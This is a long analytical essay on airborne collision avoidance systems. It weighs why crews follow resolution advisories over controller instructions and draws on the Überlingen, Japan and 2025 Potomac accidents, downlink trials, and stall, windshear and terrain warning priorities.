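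Under this rule, a crew must sometimes climb when its private information favours descending, and that information could be right. For this reason Ladkin opposed the BFU's recommendation to make compliance mandatory. Researchers had proved the ACAS algorithms correct for two aircraft, but not for every encounter between three. In one of his examples, A and B are flying towards each other while C descends towards them. The units send B up and A down, and then have to resolve B's conflict with C by sending C down too. He could not establish how the logic would then keep A and C apart. He considered a mandate "at best premature" until someone had determined when the algorithms work.

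Peter Brooker, a former chief scientist at the British air traffic company NATS, disagreed in 2008. Ladkin (2012) reports in *Aerial Collision Avoidance*, a message to a mailing list, that Brooker did not consider it "wise" to recommend verifying the algorithms.

The gap in the proofs is a good reason to analyse three-aircraft encounters, but a weaker reason to let pilots choose, because no one has proved that pilots' judgement or controllers' instructions resolve those encounters either. Ladkin also accepted much of the coordination argument. He wanted the conflicting procedures reconciled, at least locally, so that "every pair of interacting crews has a common understanding".

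### Why the common rule does not put the controller first

The argument so far shows that both crews should obey the same source, but not that the source should be ACAS. If every crew followed the controller over ACAS, they would also be obeying the same source, and that rule would probably have prevented both accidents.

If both crews at Überlingen had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at flight level 360 while the Tupolev descended beneath it. Ladkin estimates that they would have missed each other by about 600 feet. Judging by the height of the actual collision, 34,890 feet, the gap would have been about 1,000 feet. Over Japan, the DC-10 would likewise have stayed at flight level 370. If the 747 had kept descending at the rate it held before its captain pushed the nose down further, it would have passed about 1,000 feet below.

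Ladkin uses the first of these counterfactuals to argue that ACAS was a necessary cause of the collision at Überlingen. Without its RA, the Boeing would not have descended, and without that descent, the aircraft would not have collided. The reasoning is sound, but by the same test the controller's order was also a necessary cause, assuming that the Tupolev's crew would otherwise have followed their RA or stayed level. Both accidents are evidence against mixing the two sources, but we can't tell from them which one to drop.

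A rule that puts the controller first is hard to apply to a crew that has received no new instruction. The Boeing's crew were in that position, with a clearance to fly at flight level 360 and an RA to descend. If the clearance outranks the RA, both crews obey the controller, but no crew may ever leave its clearance to follow an RA. ACAS then cannot do much of what it is for, which is to rescue aircraft that a controller has put at the same level by mistake. If only a new instruction outranks the RA, the Tupolev's crew follow the controller and the Boeing's crew follow ACAS, which is what they did.

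A controller-first rule therefore gives both crews the same source to obey only if they give up most of what ACAS offers. The reason to choose ACAS instead is that crews need protection that still works when the controller has made a mistake. How strong that reason is depends on how often the controller is wrong by the time an RA occurs, and on whether ACAS then has better information, including more recent data.

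An ACAS-first rule has a similar gap, but the units can partly close it. According to EUROCONTROL, in most encounters between two aircraft with TCAS II, only one receives an RA. The other crew must keep following the controller's instructions, and the controller may not know about the RA and could send them in the same direction as the first aircraft. However, the first aircraft's unit has already sent a restriction to theirs. If their movement makes the first aircraft a threat to them, any RA they receive will have the opposite sense to the first aircraft's, and they must then follow it.

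### When the other aircraft has no ACAS

ACAS can issue an RA against any aircraft whose transponder reports its altitude, including many that have no ACAS. The pilot must follow the RA in those cases too, but the coordination argument doesn't explain why, because the other aircraft has no ACAS unit to restrict and its crew receives no matching RA.

In the table, an aircraft without ACAS that continues in level flight is in the middle column. The crew with the RA then get 460 feet whether they climb or descend, and only staying level fails. They have a strong reason to move, but coordination gives them no reason to move in the RA's direction. That reason has to come from the encounter itself. If the other aircraft is already descending, for instance, ACAS will tend to choose "climb", and a crew that descends instead will be moving the same way as the other aircraft. The technical guidance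 that ICAO quoted in 2002 covers such encounters. It tells pilots to avoid manoeuvres opposite to any RA because they may reduce the vertical separation, and adds that this is "particularly true" when the RAs are coordinated.

The same rule applies in both cases partly because most traffic displays do not identify the other aircraft. A crew may not know whether that aircraft has ACAS, and they should not have to work it out with seconds left.

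The other aircraft's pilot may be following instructions from a controller who does not know about the RA. If the controller tells that pilot to climb while the RA tells the first crew to climb, no ACAS unit in the second aircraft will contradict the order. The first crew must rely on their own unit to detect the other aircraft's movement and change the RA in time.

When ICAO explained its amendments in 2003, it gave a separate reason for each duty. It justified the ban on manoeuvring against an RA by the need for coordination. It justified the duty to follow an RA against a controller's instruction by the risk that a controller who is unaware of the RA may contradict it, which can happen whether or not the other aircraft carries ACAS.

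## What the collision-avoidance system knows and what the controller knows

Both crews should obey one source so that their maneuvers are coordinated. The usual argument for choosing ACAS is that its data is fresher than the controller's and its orders reach the pilot sooner. It does have these advantages, but it has only a small part of the information needed to manage the traffic.

### Fresher data and a faster order

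Most of the figures in this table come from EUROCONTROL. The radar interval at Zurich comes from the BFU.

| | ACAS | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| New position data | Every second | Every 4 to 10 seconds (12 seconds at Zurich on the night of the collision) |
| Altitude of the aircraft carrying ACAS | In steps of 1 foot | In steps of 25 or 100 feet |
| Altitude of the other aircraft | In steps of 25 or 100 feet | In steps of 25 or 100 feet |
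| Direction of the other aircraft | Usually within 5 degrees, occasionally more than 30 degrees out | Good |
| Sources of position data | One | Often several |
| Clearances | None | Those the controller has issued |
| How an order reaches the pilot | A voice and a display in the cockpit | By radio, with a read-back from the crew |

An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses about 33 feet every second, so if the controller's data are 10 seconds old, the altitude on the screen is wrong by about 330 feet. By the end of Zurich's 12-second interval, the error would be 400 feet. Horizontal distances also go out of date. The aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about a fifth of a nautical mile a second, so they came about 2.4 nautical miles closer between radar pictures.

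Ground computers track vertical speed as well as altitude, so they can make up for some of this delay by estimating how far a steady descent has continued since the last report. But they cannot allow for a manoeuvre that began after that report, such as a crew's response to a new RA. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's ACAS unit recorded the Boeing's descent 20 seconds before it appeared on the controller's screen.

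ACAS has less of an advantage in altitude. It takes its own aircraft's altitude from the onboard instruments, but for the other aircraft it depends on the same transponder reports as the controller. About a quarter of the aircraft observed by radar in Europe report in 100-foot steps, and TCAS II works out their vertical speed from the time they take to cross each step. An aircraft that begins descending at 500 feet a minute needs 12 seconds to cross a 100-foot step, compared with 3 seconds for a 25-foot step. ACAS may therefore be slow to detect a gentle manoeuvre even though it gets new data every second.

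A controller's order also takes longer to deliver than an RA, which is only a few words long. The controller has to notice the conflict, choose an instruction, wait for a free frequency and speak. The first order to the Tupolev took nearly eight seconds to say, which is more than half the warning time an RA gives at low altitude.

The read-back takes up more time, but it lets the controller check that the crew understood. ACAS has no equivalent.

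### What ACAS leaves out

ACAS has no record of where each aircraft is going or what its crew have been told. In its simplest form, the TCAS II calculation estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. At Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at a fifth of a nautical mile a second, which gave about 35 seconds, the threshold for an RA at that altitude.

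The result is accurate if the aircraft are on a collision course. If they will pass well apart, it is inaccurate, and ACAS may issue an unnecessary RA. TCAS II has a filter that suppresses many of these RAs when it can reliably predict a wide horizontal miss, but the filter stops working if either aircraft manoeuvres.

ACAS also has no information about where a climbing pilot intends to level off. Suppose an aircraft above flight level 200 is climbing to a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft. One condition for an RA in the climbing aircraft is that the two would reach the same height within 35 seconds if it kept climbing at its current rate. At 3,000 feet a minute, it would climb 1,750 feet in that time, so it meets the condition while still 750 feet below its cleared level. At 1,500 feet a minute, it would climb only 875 feet, so it levels off before meeting the condition.

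ICAO recommends that pilots climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet a minute over the last 1,000 feet before their assigned level when they know of traffic at the next level. According to EUROCONTROL, most resolution advisories (RAs) occur within 2,000 feet of the aircraft's assigned level. In radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, 64 per cent of first RAs were instructions to level off.

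The poor directional data have a limited effect on RAs, because TCAS II doesn't need the direction to choose between a climb and a descent. It uses direction only for the display and the filter. But an error of 5 degrees puts an aircraft 10 nautical miles away almost a mile from its true position, and an error of 30 degrees puts it about five miles off. Because of these errors, ACAS cannot tell a pilot which way to turn, while a controller often can.

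### Third aircraft

ACAS selects an RA to avoid the aircraft it has classed as threats. It does not account for other traffic that would become a threat only if the crew followed the RA. A controller may know about that traffic because they directed it there.

The risk is clearest in a holding pattern, where aircraft waiting to land circle at levels 1,000 feet apart. If one descends 400 feet to avoid a threat, it comes within 600 feet of the aircraft below. At the altitudes where aircraft usually hold, that is close enough vertically for another RA. The lower aircraft may then descend towards a fourth. EUROCONTROL calls this a domino effect and says it is rare.

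Once a third aircraft becomes a threat, ACAS can direct the crew above all the threats, below all of them, or between them. Fewer than 1 per cent of RAs involve more than one threat. EUROCONTROL accepts that controllers' concern about third aircraft is reasonable, but concludes that avoiding the immediate collision must come first.

That seems right when the third aircraft is a possible problem and the first is seconds away. But it relies on ACAS detecting the third aircraft, and ACAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. EUROCONTROL lists an RA that sends a crew into the path of an undetected aircraft as one way ACAS could cause a collision. A controller with primary radar, which detects reflections from the aircraft itself, might see the danger.

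### Why ACAS ignores clearances

EUROCONTROL explains that ACAS was designed not to use clearances, pilots' intentions or the flight management system, so that it remains independent of them. ACAS exists to catch errors made on the ground, and a system that relied on the controller's plan would repeat any mistakes in it. At Überlingen both aircraft were flying at the level controllers had assigned them, so a system that treated a valid clearance as evidence of safety would have found nothing wrong.

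Because ACAS works independently of air traffic control, it issues many unnecessary RAs that clearance data would prevent. If ACAS had a record that the climbing aircraft was due to stop 1,000 feet below the other, it could withhold the RA. But it would also withhold the RA if the crew had misheard their clearance and were going to keep climbing. By the time they passed their cleared level, much of the warning time would be gone.

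Airbus found a way to use the pilot's intended altitude without giving it to ACAS. On the A350, and on A320-family aircraft built since early 2021, the flight guidance computers respond to a TA by reducing the vertical speed as the aircraft approaches the altitude the pilot selected. This prevents most of the conditions that lead to an RA during a normal level-off. If the aircraft fails to level off, ACAS can still issue an RA.

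### The controller's conflict alert

Controllers have their own automatic alarm, Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA), which warns on the radar screen that two aircraft have lost separation or are about to. STCA and ACAS work independently, and the only data they have in common are the altitude reports from aircraft transponders. A fault in one system should therefore leave the other working, although a wrong altitude report could cause errors in both.

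STCA does not suggest a solution, so the controller has to choose an instruction, transmit it and rely on the crew to follow it. Some versions also use the altitude the pilot has selected, which the aircraft transmits to the ground, to reduce unwanted alerts about aircraft that are going to level off. STCA can use such information because ACAS remains as a further defence if it is wrong.

According to EUROCONTROL, the short-term conflict alert (STCA) should ideally come at least 30 seconds before the first resolution advisory (RA). In practice, the interval varies widely. At Überlingen, Karlsruhe's system gave its alert 92 seconds before the RAs, while Zurich's visual alert was unavailable. Over Japan in 2001, the conflict alert came 19 seconds before the first RA, and the trainee controller began an instruction 12 seconds after the alert, 7 seconds before the RA.

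STCA may warn the controller after the crew have received an RA, especially if an aircraft manoeuvres suddenly. A controller who responds promptly and sensibly to the warning can therefore contradict the RA.

ACAS thus has better information than the controller on one question, whether this aircraft should go up or down to miss that one. This advantage lasts about half a minute, based on an average RA of 25 seconds in the European radar data. The controller usually has better information about what the crews have been told, where they are going and which other aircraft are in the way. Precedence is easier to defend on the basis of this narrow, brief advantage than on the claim that ACAS has better information overall. This basis also fits the limits of the rule, which gives ACAS authority over vertical speed only and returns it to the controller afterwards.

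### Whether an RA shows that the controller has failed

Separation is still intact at the time of more than two-thirds of European RAs, according to EUROCONTROL, so its figures don't support defending precedence on the grounds that an RA proves the controller has already failed. The radar data cover about 9 million flight hours and 1,242 first RAs, and most aircraft were still more than 800 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. Many of these crews were probably climbing or descending to a properly separated level, but too fast for ACAS to rule out a collision.

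Aircraft can still be properly separated when the controller does not have the situation under control. At Überlingen, the aircraft were still farther apart than Zurich's normal horizontal minimum when the resolution advisories came, but the controller's last chance to preserve separation had passed more than a minute earlier. Separation can also be lost without a controller's mistake, for example when a crew flies through their assigned level.

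ICAO has a more useful test for unnecessary RAs, based on how close the aircraft would have come without ACAS. Above flight level 100, an RA counts as a nuisance unless the aircraft would have come within 2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically at the same time. Below that level, the horizontal limit is 1.2 nautical miles. Investigators can apply this test to recorded data, but nobody can apply it reliably during the encounter.

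The two-thirds figure is also too broad to settle who should have precedence, because it includes encounters in which the controller and ACAS did not disagree about direction. A "level off" RA, for example, interrupts a climb to an assigned level but does not require the crew to descend. The figure does not show how often the controller's instruction was the safer choice when it directly opposed an RA, and the rule cannot be judged by its results without that information.

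The rule can rest on the weaker premise that the crew cannot tell in time whether the controller is right. Following an unnecessary RA usually takes the aircraft no more than a few hundred feet from its clearance, while ignoring a necessary one may lead to a collision. It would therefore make sense to follow every RA even if most were unnecessary, provided the manoeuvres rarely create new conflicts.

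### Showing the RA to the controller

Part of the controller's disadvantage comes from waiting for the pilot to report the RA, and that part looks easy to remove. Pilots often report late or not at all. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025) cites 2009 studies which found that pilots took up to 16 seconds to report half of all RAs. They reported only 48 per cent of "climb" and "descend" RAs.

RA downlink avoids the wait by sending the RA to the ground automatically. In one method, a Mode S radar interrogates the aircraft and receives the RA in the transponder's reply. Because the radar antenna rotates, the message may be delayed until the next sweep. In another method, the ACAS unit broadcasts the RA, every second on newer equipment and every eight seconds on older equipment.

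The ground system then has to process the message, so the RA can reach the controller's screen several seconds late. Some displays show only that an RA exists, while others also show its direction. Controllers do not see TAs.

Danish investigators raised the idea of showing RAs to controllers in 2001 after an incident at Copenhagen, and the BFU recommended developing downlink in its Überlingen report. A working paper presented to ICAO's Eleventh Air Navigation Conference also favoured the idea but warned that the delay could be significant.

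At Überlingen, downlink could not have prevented the controller's first order to descend, because he finished giving it just as the RAs began. A message that reached him within the next seven seconds might have kept him from repeating the order. But if the message had relied on a radar that updated only every 12 seconds, as Zurich's did, it could have arrived too late.

The research company QinetiQ (2007) modelled the delays for two methods of downlink. Its preliminary results were more optimistic and indicated that, in safety-critical situations, the information would arrive in time to prevent unwanted intervention by the controller.

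### What the trials found

European researchers first tested how controllers would use downlinked RAs in November 2003, and EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009) describes that trial. Two later trials compared controllers' work with and without downlink. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) covers the trial in late 2005, which involved twelve controllers from four European centres. Its *RADE-2T Experimental Report* (2007) covers the trial in January 2006, which involved four approach controllers from two units. The researchers also varied whether pilots reported RAs promptly or late, to see whether downlink helped when a report was missing.

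According to SKYbrary, the simulations of 2005 and 2006 provided evidence that downlink improves controllers' awareness and makes them less likely to issue a clearance to an aircraft that is following an RA. The researchers found no harmful effects, such as controllers concentrating too much on the RA, but the two reports cover only 16 controllers, too few to rule out a rare harm. The feasibility study behind the trials, completed in 2007, concluded that downlink was technically feasible and might improve safety, but it did not have enough data to estimate by how much.

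Later work did not settle the question. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's air traffic modernisation programme, described real-time simulations in Langen, Germany, in *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller working position* (2014). The simulations confirmed that downlink was feasible, but could not establish the best procedure, the best display or the effect on safety. The equipment could not reproduce authentic RAs, so the researchers collected no quantitative results. SKYbrary also calls SESAR's research inconclusive, although it says the project it describes held no real-time simulations.

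Some countries nevertheless use downlink. SKYbrary reports that by April 2015 several air traffic providers had decided to introduce it, but does not name them. The UK CAA, however, had asked Britain's provider not to use the function, even though the provider's systems included it.

ICAO has published no provisions for using downlink, so each country has to decide what a controller should do on seeing an RA that the pilot has not reported. Under normal procedures, the controller is expected to keep issuing instructions until the pilot reports the RA. A displayed RA is a reason to stop, but it may already be out of date, and the pilot does not know that the controller can see it. In rare cases, the controller could see an RA that the pilot does not have.

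### Whether a controller who sees the RA should have the last word

If downlink became fast and reliable, a controller could see the RA as well as the clearances and the surrounding traffic. One could then object that the controller, being better informed, should be allowed to overrule ACAS.

Suppose an RA occurs 25 seconds before the closest point of approach. It appears on the controller's screen after four seconds, and the controller takes another five to decide that the RA is wrong. Giving an instruction as long as the first order at Überlingen takes eight more. The crew then have eight seconds left, and if they need five to react, they have three to manoeuvre. If the controller also has to redirect the other crew, a second instruction of the same length ends at the closest point of approach.

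The crews cannot safely wait for the controller's decision, because they would lose most of the time in which the RA could work. If they follow the RA at once, a contrary instruction from the controller asks them to reverse a manoeuvre already under way. If only one crew reverses, the two aircraft may move in the same direction.

A change in the RA makes the timing worse. If ACAS reverses an RA, the controller's screen could for a few seconds show the opposite of what the crew had just been told to do. The radar data contain only five reversals, compared with 1,242 first RAs. But ACAS reverses an RA because the original one is failing, and a controller watching such an encounter would have strong reasons to intervene.

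Downlink therefore removes one reason for giving the RA precedence, which is that the controller does not know about it. It does not make the controller's radar data newer or shorten the time needed to give an instruction, and both crews still need to follow the same source of instructions. If controllers could overrule ACAS, they would also lose the protection that its independence provides, since a controller could reject a correct RA because of the same mistake that made it necessary. The Zurich controller believed that the threat was to the Tupolev's right. Seeing a "climb" RA might have made him question his order, or he might have insisted on the order anyway.

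The controller can make better use of the information by leaving alone the crew that received the RA. According to SKYbrary, downlink could let controllers give nearby aircraft more current traffic information and plan better for when the conflict ends. For example, a controller who sees that an aircraft is about to leave its level can warn the crew flying 1,000 feet below it, whom ACAS may not yet have alerted.

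## Stall, windshear and terrain warnings that outrank the advisory

Stall, windshear and terrain warnings outrank a resolution advisory (RA). ACAS cannot detect any of these dangers. Its only information about the ground comes from the radio altimeter, which measures the height directly below the aircraft.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, usually because the aircraft is flying too slowly. If a pilot raises the nose to follow a "climb" RA without enough power, the aircraft slows and may stall. It then loses height, so continuing to follow the RA would not produce the climb.

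Windshear is a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Near the ground, it can reduce an aircraft's airspeed so much that the aircraft starts to sink, and the crew need all the available power to climb away. Following an RA to level off or descend would end that climb.

Terrain warnings come from a ground proximity warning system (GPWS) or a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which also checks the ground ahead. The most urgent warnings are instructions to pull up, the opposite of a "descend" RA.

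An RA means that a collision is possible. Many aircraft that receive one would have missed each other anyway, and if the danger is real, the other crew may still avoid it. Only the crew receiving a terrain warning can prevent the crash. A pilot who keeps descending to follow an RA despite a correct terrain warning therefore accepts an almost certain crash to avoid a possible collision. Terrain warnings can be false too, but a crew in cloud or darkness has little chance of finding that out in time.

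The UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* gives ground proximity and windshear warnings precedence over the advisory. EUROCONTROL adds stall warnings, and says all three take precedence particularly when the aircraft is less than 2,500 feet above the ground.

### How a warning displaces an RA

Terrain and windshear warnings automatically silence ACAS. The unit switches to traffic advisory (TA) only mode, replacing any resolution advisory (RA) in progress with a TA, without the spoken "traffic, traffic". The pilot therefore does not have to choose between hearing "descend" and "pull up" at the same time.

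ACAS stays in TA-only mode for 10 seconds after the warning ends, so the crew get no RAs during that time. EUROCONTROL gives conflicting accounts of whether they hear new TAs or only see them. At low altitude, an RA may come only 15 seconds before the closest point of approach. If one was due just as a terrain warning ended, the delay would leave the crew 5 seconds, which is all the time ACAS allows for a pilot to react.

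EUROCONTROL describes no automatic change of this kind for a stall warning. The RA stays on the display, and the pilot has to give the stall warning priority.

*Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017), certification guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), helps explain why this is left to the pilot. TCAS II receives only a few inputs about the aircraft's performance, so it cannot detect every situation where a climb would be dangerous. It may order a manoeuvre that sharply reduces the margin above the stall, or sets off the stall warning, if the aircraft is banked more than 15 degrees, has lost an engine, is flying unusually slowly or has landing gear that will not retract. The FAA wants the flight manual to describe this limitation so that crews can respond to it.

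### Whether the three warnings have an order among themselves

European certification guidance ranks terrain and windshear warnings, but not stall warnings. *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.070 Failure mode*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's standards for terrain warning equipment, includes a table of 23 numbered alerts. A warning that the aircraft is already in windshear comes first, followed by three kinds of terrain warning. The pull-up warning for terrain ahead is seventh, and a warning of windshear ahead is eighth. TCAS RAs appear below the numbered alerts, without a rank.

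The priority of a warning therefore depends on how close the danger is as well as its type. A terrain warning ranks below a warning of windshear the aircraft has already entered, but above a warning of windshear ahead.

This table sets priorities for the equipment, not the order in which pilots should deal with dangers. Pilots would seldom need to rank windshear and terrain, since the escape from both is to climb. A stall warning is different because it limits how steeply the aircraft can climb. According to the FAA, windshear recovery procedures let pilots trade airspeed for climb until they are close to the stall warning.

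American guidance on cockpit alerts does not rank stall warnings, windshear warnings and resolution advisories (RAs) against each other. The digest published by the US Department of Transportation (2013) gives all three as examples of time-critical alerts, the class that needs the fastest response.

### A "climb" RA at maximum altitude

An airliner at the maximum altitude for its current weight has little thrust to spare for a "climb" RA, but the crew can trade speed for height. If thrust still equals drag, slowing by 10 knots from a true airspeed of 450 knots provides enough energy to climb almost 400 feet, roughly the height change many RAs need.

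The FAA tells manufacturers not to suppress "climb" resolution advisories just because the aircraft might exceed its maximum certified altitude by several hundred feet. Manufacturers must check that the aircraft can then accelerate and return to its original speed and altitude, though it may sink about 200 feet below that altitude in the process.

On some aircraft with TCAS II, the installers have suppressed "climb" and "increase climb" RAs at altitudes where the aircraft cannot perform them. The crew instead hear "monitor vertical speed", an RA that forbids a descent but does not require a climb. ACAS Xa lacks this feature, so crews using it could receive a "climb" RA in the same situation.

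Suppressing climb RAs removes half of TCAS II's options. The FAA points out that the system will then more often send the aircraft through the other's altitude, which can fail if the other aircraft manoeuvres. At low height it will issue more descent RAs, and below the height at which it stops issuing those, it may have no RA to issue.

For these reasons the FAA accepts some loss of speed. Its standard tests require most aircraft to stay above 1.2 times the stall speed during the RA, but in a rare worst case the speed may fall almost to the point that triggers the stall warning. If the pilot has to end the climb a second or two early, the FAA considers the effect on collision avoidance negligible and the result safer than having no "climb" RA.

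A pilot at maximum altitude who receives a climb resolution advisory (RA) should begin the climb, let the speed fall and watch for the stall warning. If the warning comes, the pilot must respond to it even though the RA continues, but must not choose to descend as another way to avoid the traffic.

Responding to a stall warning during a climb RA is difficult if the recovery makes the aircraft lose height, because the pilot must not oppose the RA. The pilot can comply with both by lowering the nose only as far as the recovery requires, then resuming as much of the climb as the aircraft can manage. Refusing to lower the nose at all would risk a much larger and less controlled loss of height.

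### A terrain warning during a "descend" RA

Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other at the same height over a valley. The first receives a "descend" RA and the second a "climb" RA. The first is still 3,000 feet above the valley floor, so its ACAS unit does not inhibit the "descend" RA. But a ridge lies ahead, and seconds later TAWS issues a "pull up" warning.

The pilots must climb at once. ACAS cancels the "descend" RA, so they are no longer manoeuvring against an RA, but they are now climbing towards an aircraft that is also climbing. If their aircraft is 250 feet below the other and climbing 1,500 feet a minute faster, it will close the gap in 10 seconds.

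When a terrain warning cancels the first aircraft's RA, the second aircraft's ACAS can still respond. The first aircraft's RA had restricted the second to upward RAs, but that restriction should end with the cancellation. The second aircraft's ACAS then treats the first aircraft as one with a transponder but no ACAS, and can strengthen or reverse its own climb RA depending on how the first aircraft moves.

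Cancelling the RA spares the first crew two conflicting orders and also protects the second aircraft. If the first unit kept its "descend" RA while the crew pulled up, it would continue to restrict the second unit based on a descent that was no longer happening.

The protection is weaker than before, because only one crew now has an RA and its ACAS has to detect the pull-up from altitude reports. If the second aircraft has no ACAS, neither crew gets an RA until the 10 seconds are over, and they must rely on the controller and their own eyes. Pulling up is still safer, because the two aircraft may still miss each other, while an aircraft that continued its descent would almost certainly hit the ridge.

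A stall warning during a "climb" RA does not cancel the RA, so the first aircraft's unit keeps restricting the second aircraft to downward RAs. If the first crew have to lose height while recovering, the second aircraft may be descending too, and the restriction limits how its unit can respond.

### When crews select TA-only mode themselves

Pilots can also switch RAs off if the authorities and the aircraft's operating manual allow it. The usual reasons are an engine failure or an emergency descent. With one engine out, the aircraft may be unable to climb as fast as a "climb" RA requires, and TCAS II may not have the input it needs to account for this. In an emergency descent, the crew have to lose height quickly, whatever RA ACAS might issue.

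A crew in TA-only mode depend on the other aircraft to move. If both are in that mode, neither receives an RA.

Some authorities also allow TA-only mode during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where aircraft fly side by side and ACAS may issue unnecessary RAs. This is harder to defend than using the mode after an engine failure, because a parallel approach doesn't limit what the aircraft can do, and a third aircraft could stray into the approach path. ICAO recommends keeping RAs on even there, and EUROCONTROL agrees that the protection matters more than an occasional unnecessary RA.

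### RAs withheld near the ground

ACAS also withholds alerts below set heights above the ground, even if no other warning is active. Each limit has a margin of 100 feet, so that alerts do not switch on and off repeatedly as an aircraft crosses hilly ground.

| Withheld alert | Nominal height above ground | Limit when descending | Limit when climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increase descent" RA | 1,550 ft | 1,450 ft | 1,650 ft |
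| "Descend" RA | 1,100 ft | 1,000 ft | 1,200 ft |
| All RAs | 1,000 ft | 900 ft | 1,100 ft |
| Spoken TA | 500 ft | 400 ft | 600 ft |

If an aircraft descends through these limits during an RA, ACAS weakens the order in steps. "Increase descent" becomes "descend", and "descend" becomes "monitor vertical speed". At the last RA limit, a silent TA replaces the order. The crew do not hear "clear of conflict", because the other aircraft may still be a threat.

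EUROCONTROL says these limits are meant to reduce the risk of hitting the ground and to avoid distracting crews in critical phases of flight. The risk of hitting the ground justifies withholding a "descend" RA, but not a "climb" RA, which would take the aircraft away from the ground. Avoiding distraction justifies withholding both. A collision in 2025 showed the danger of withholding every RA.

### The collision near Washington in 2025

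On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the airliner and the three in the helicopter died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, in 2026.

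The airliner, a CRJ700 flying as American Airlines flight 5342, had been approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. The new approach took it close to a published helicopter route along the river. The helicopter was on that route, flying above the route's maximum altitude. One controller was handling both aircraft on separate frequencies. Each crew could hear him speaking to the other crew but could not hear the other crew's replies.

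About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the airliner, which was then 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five aeroplanes approaching in the dark from the south. The instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes the crew responsible for keeping clear of the other aircraft by eye. The controller agreed. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the airliner.

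The controller's radar display gave a conflict alert 26 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later, he asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the airliner in sight. At about the same time, the airliner's TCAS II issued a traffic advisory (TA) when the two aircraft were about one nautical mile apart. The controller then told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction. The helicopter's instructor repeated that he had the aircraft in sight.

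The airliner was 448 feet above the ground when it received the TA. In a descent, TCAS II stops issuing RAs at 900 feet, so the airliner was about 450 feet too low for one. At its rate of descent, it would have passed below the limit for a spoken TA about six seconds later.

The airliner's pilots did not mention the TA to each other. They were turning onto their final approach at night, with the city lights behind the helicopter. The NTSB (2026) noted in a presentation to its board that the guidance their airline had adopted told them to look for the traffic after a TA and prohibited them from manoeuvring on the TA alone. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact, and the airliner's elevators moved sharply nose-up too late to avoid the collision.

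The rule about conflicting instructions did not apply to this crew, because they had received no instructions about the helicopter. ACAS could not issue an RA, and the controller had never warned them about the helicopter, which had no collision avoidance system.

The NTSB listed the limits of the alerting equipment as a contributing factor. It mainly blamed the FAA, for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on evidence of the danger, and the air traffic system, for relying too much on visual separation. It also cited the helicopter crew's failure to maintain visual separation and the heavy workload in the control tower as causes.

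### Whether RAs could continue closer to the ground

The NTSB's explanation for the low-height limits differs from EUROCONTROL's. It says engineers set them because aircraft waiting on the ground to depart were causing RAs in aircraft coming in to land. Mode S transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can prevent many of these unwanted alerts, but no one lowered the limits.

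The investigators simulated the accident with a newer system, ACAS Xa. In its standard form, it would have given the airliner's crew their TA about 8 seconds earlier, but still no RA. With a lower limit for RAs, the crew would have received one, and the risk of a collision fell by more than 90 per cent.

Such a late RA could still work. If the crew had received a "climb" RA 15 seconds before the collision, taken five seconds to react and then accelerated upward at a quarter of gravity until they were climbing at 1,500 feet a minute, they would have ended up more than 200 feet above their original path, by a rough calculation.

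Equipping the helicopter would also have helped. ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, was still under development when the NTSB reported. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a developmental version reduced the simulated risk of a near-collision by more than 50 per cent without changing the limits on the airliner. Its draft standard allows alerts down to 100 or 200 feet, but the final figure is undecided. Unlike TCAS II, it can also issue advisories to turn or change speed, which matters to a helicopter with little room to descend.

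These results come from the circumstances of one accident, so they suggest how much a lower limit might have helped there, but not how many unnecessary RAs it would cause at other airports. An aircraft that receives a "climb" RA in its landing configuration should follow the normal procedure for abandoning a landing. Crews already practise this, so the RA need not confuse them, but each unnecessary one would send an aircraft back into the traffic around the airport.

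The NTSB allowed for this uncertainty by asking the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS X and to require them on existing aircraft only if the evaluation shows they are safe. It also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on newly built airliners, and as a retrofit on those that must already carry TCAS, and to require ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the controlled airspace around the busiest American airports. These changes will take time. ACAS Xa has had a technical standard since 2018, but the NTSB reported that no aircraft was yet using it in service and that no equipment was available for the CRJ700.

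### Whether the exceptions undermine the case for ACAS

Crews must follow an RA over a controller's instruction because both aircraft need to obey the same source, and because ACAS has more recent data on whether to go up or down. Obeying a terrain warning instead of the RA appears to conflict with the first reason, since a crew that abandons a "descend" RA and pulls up is moving in the direction that ACAS has assigned to the other aircraft. The crew would have to refuse the same climb if a controller ordered it.

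The controller and ACAS both work to keep the aircraft away from each other, but the controller usually has older data. A terrain warning concerns a different danger, which ACAS cannot detect and which following the RA could make worse. Newer data on the other aircraft do not help to show whether there is a ridge ahead. A stall warning concerns whether the aircraft can perform the RA at all, which ACAS largely assumes.

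A controller may also have information that ACAS lacks, such as the position of an aircraft without a working transponder, yet the crew must still follow the RA, so missing information alone doesn't explain why a terrain warning outranks it. A terrain warning also reaches the crew directly, while a controller's order takes time to reach them by radio. In addition, the terrain warning cancels the RA and releases the other aircraft's unit from its restriction. A controller's order does neither, so if the first crew obeyed it, the other crew would keep following an RA that assumed the first crew were following theirs.

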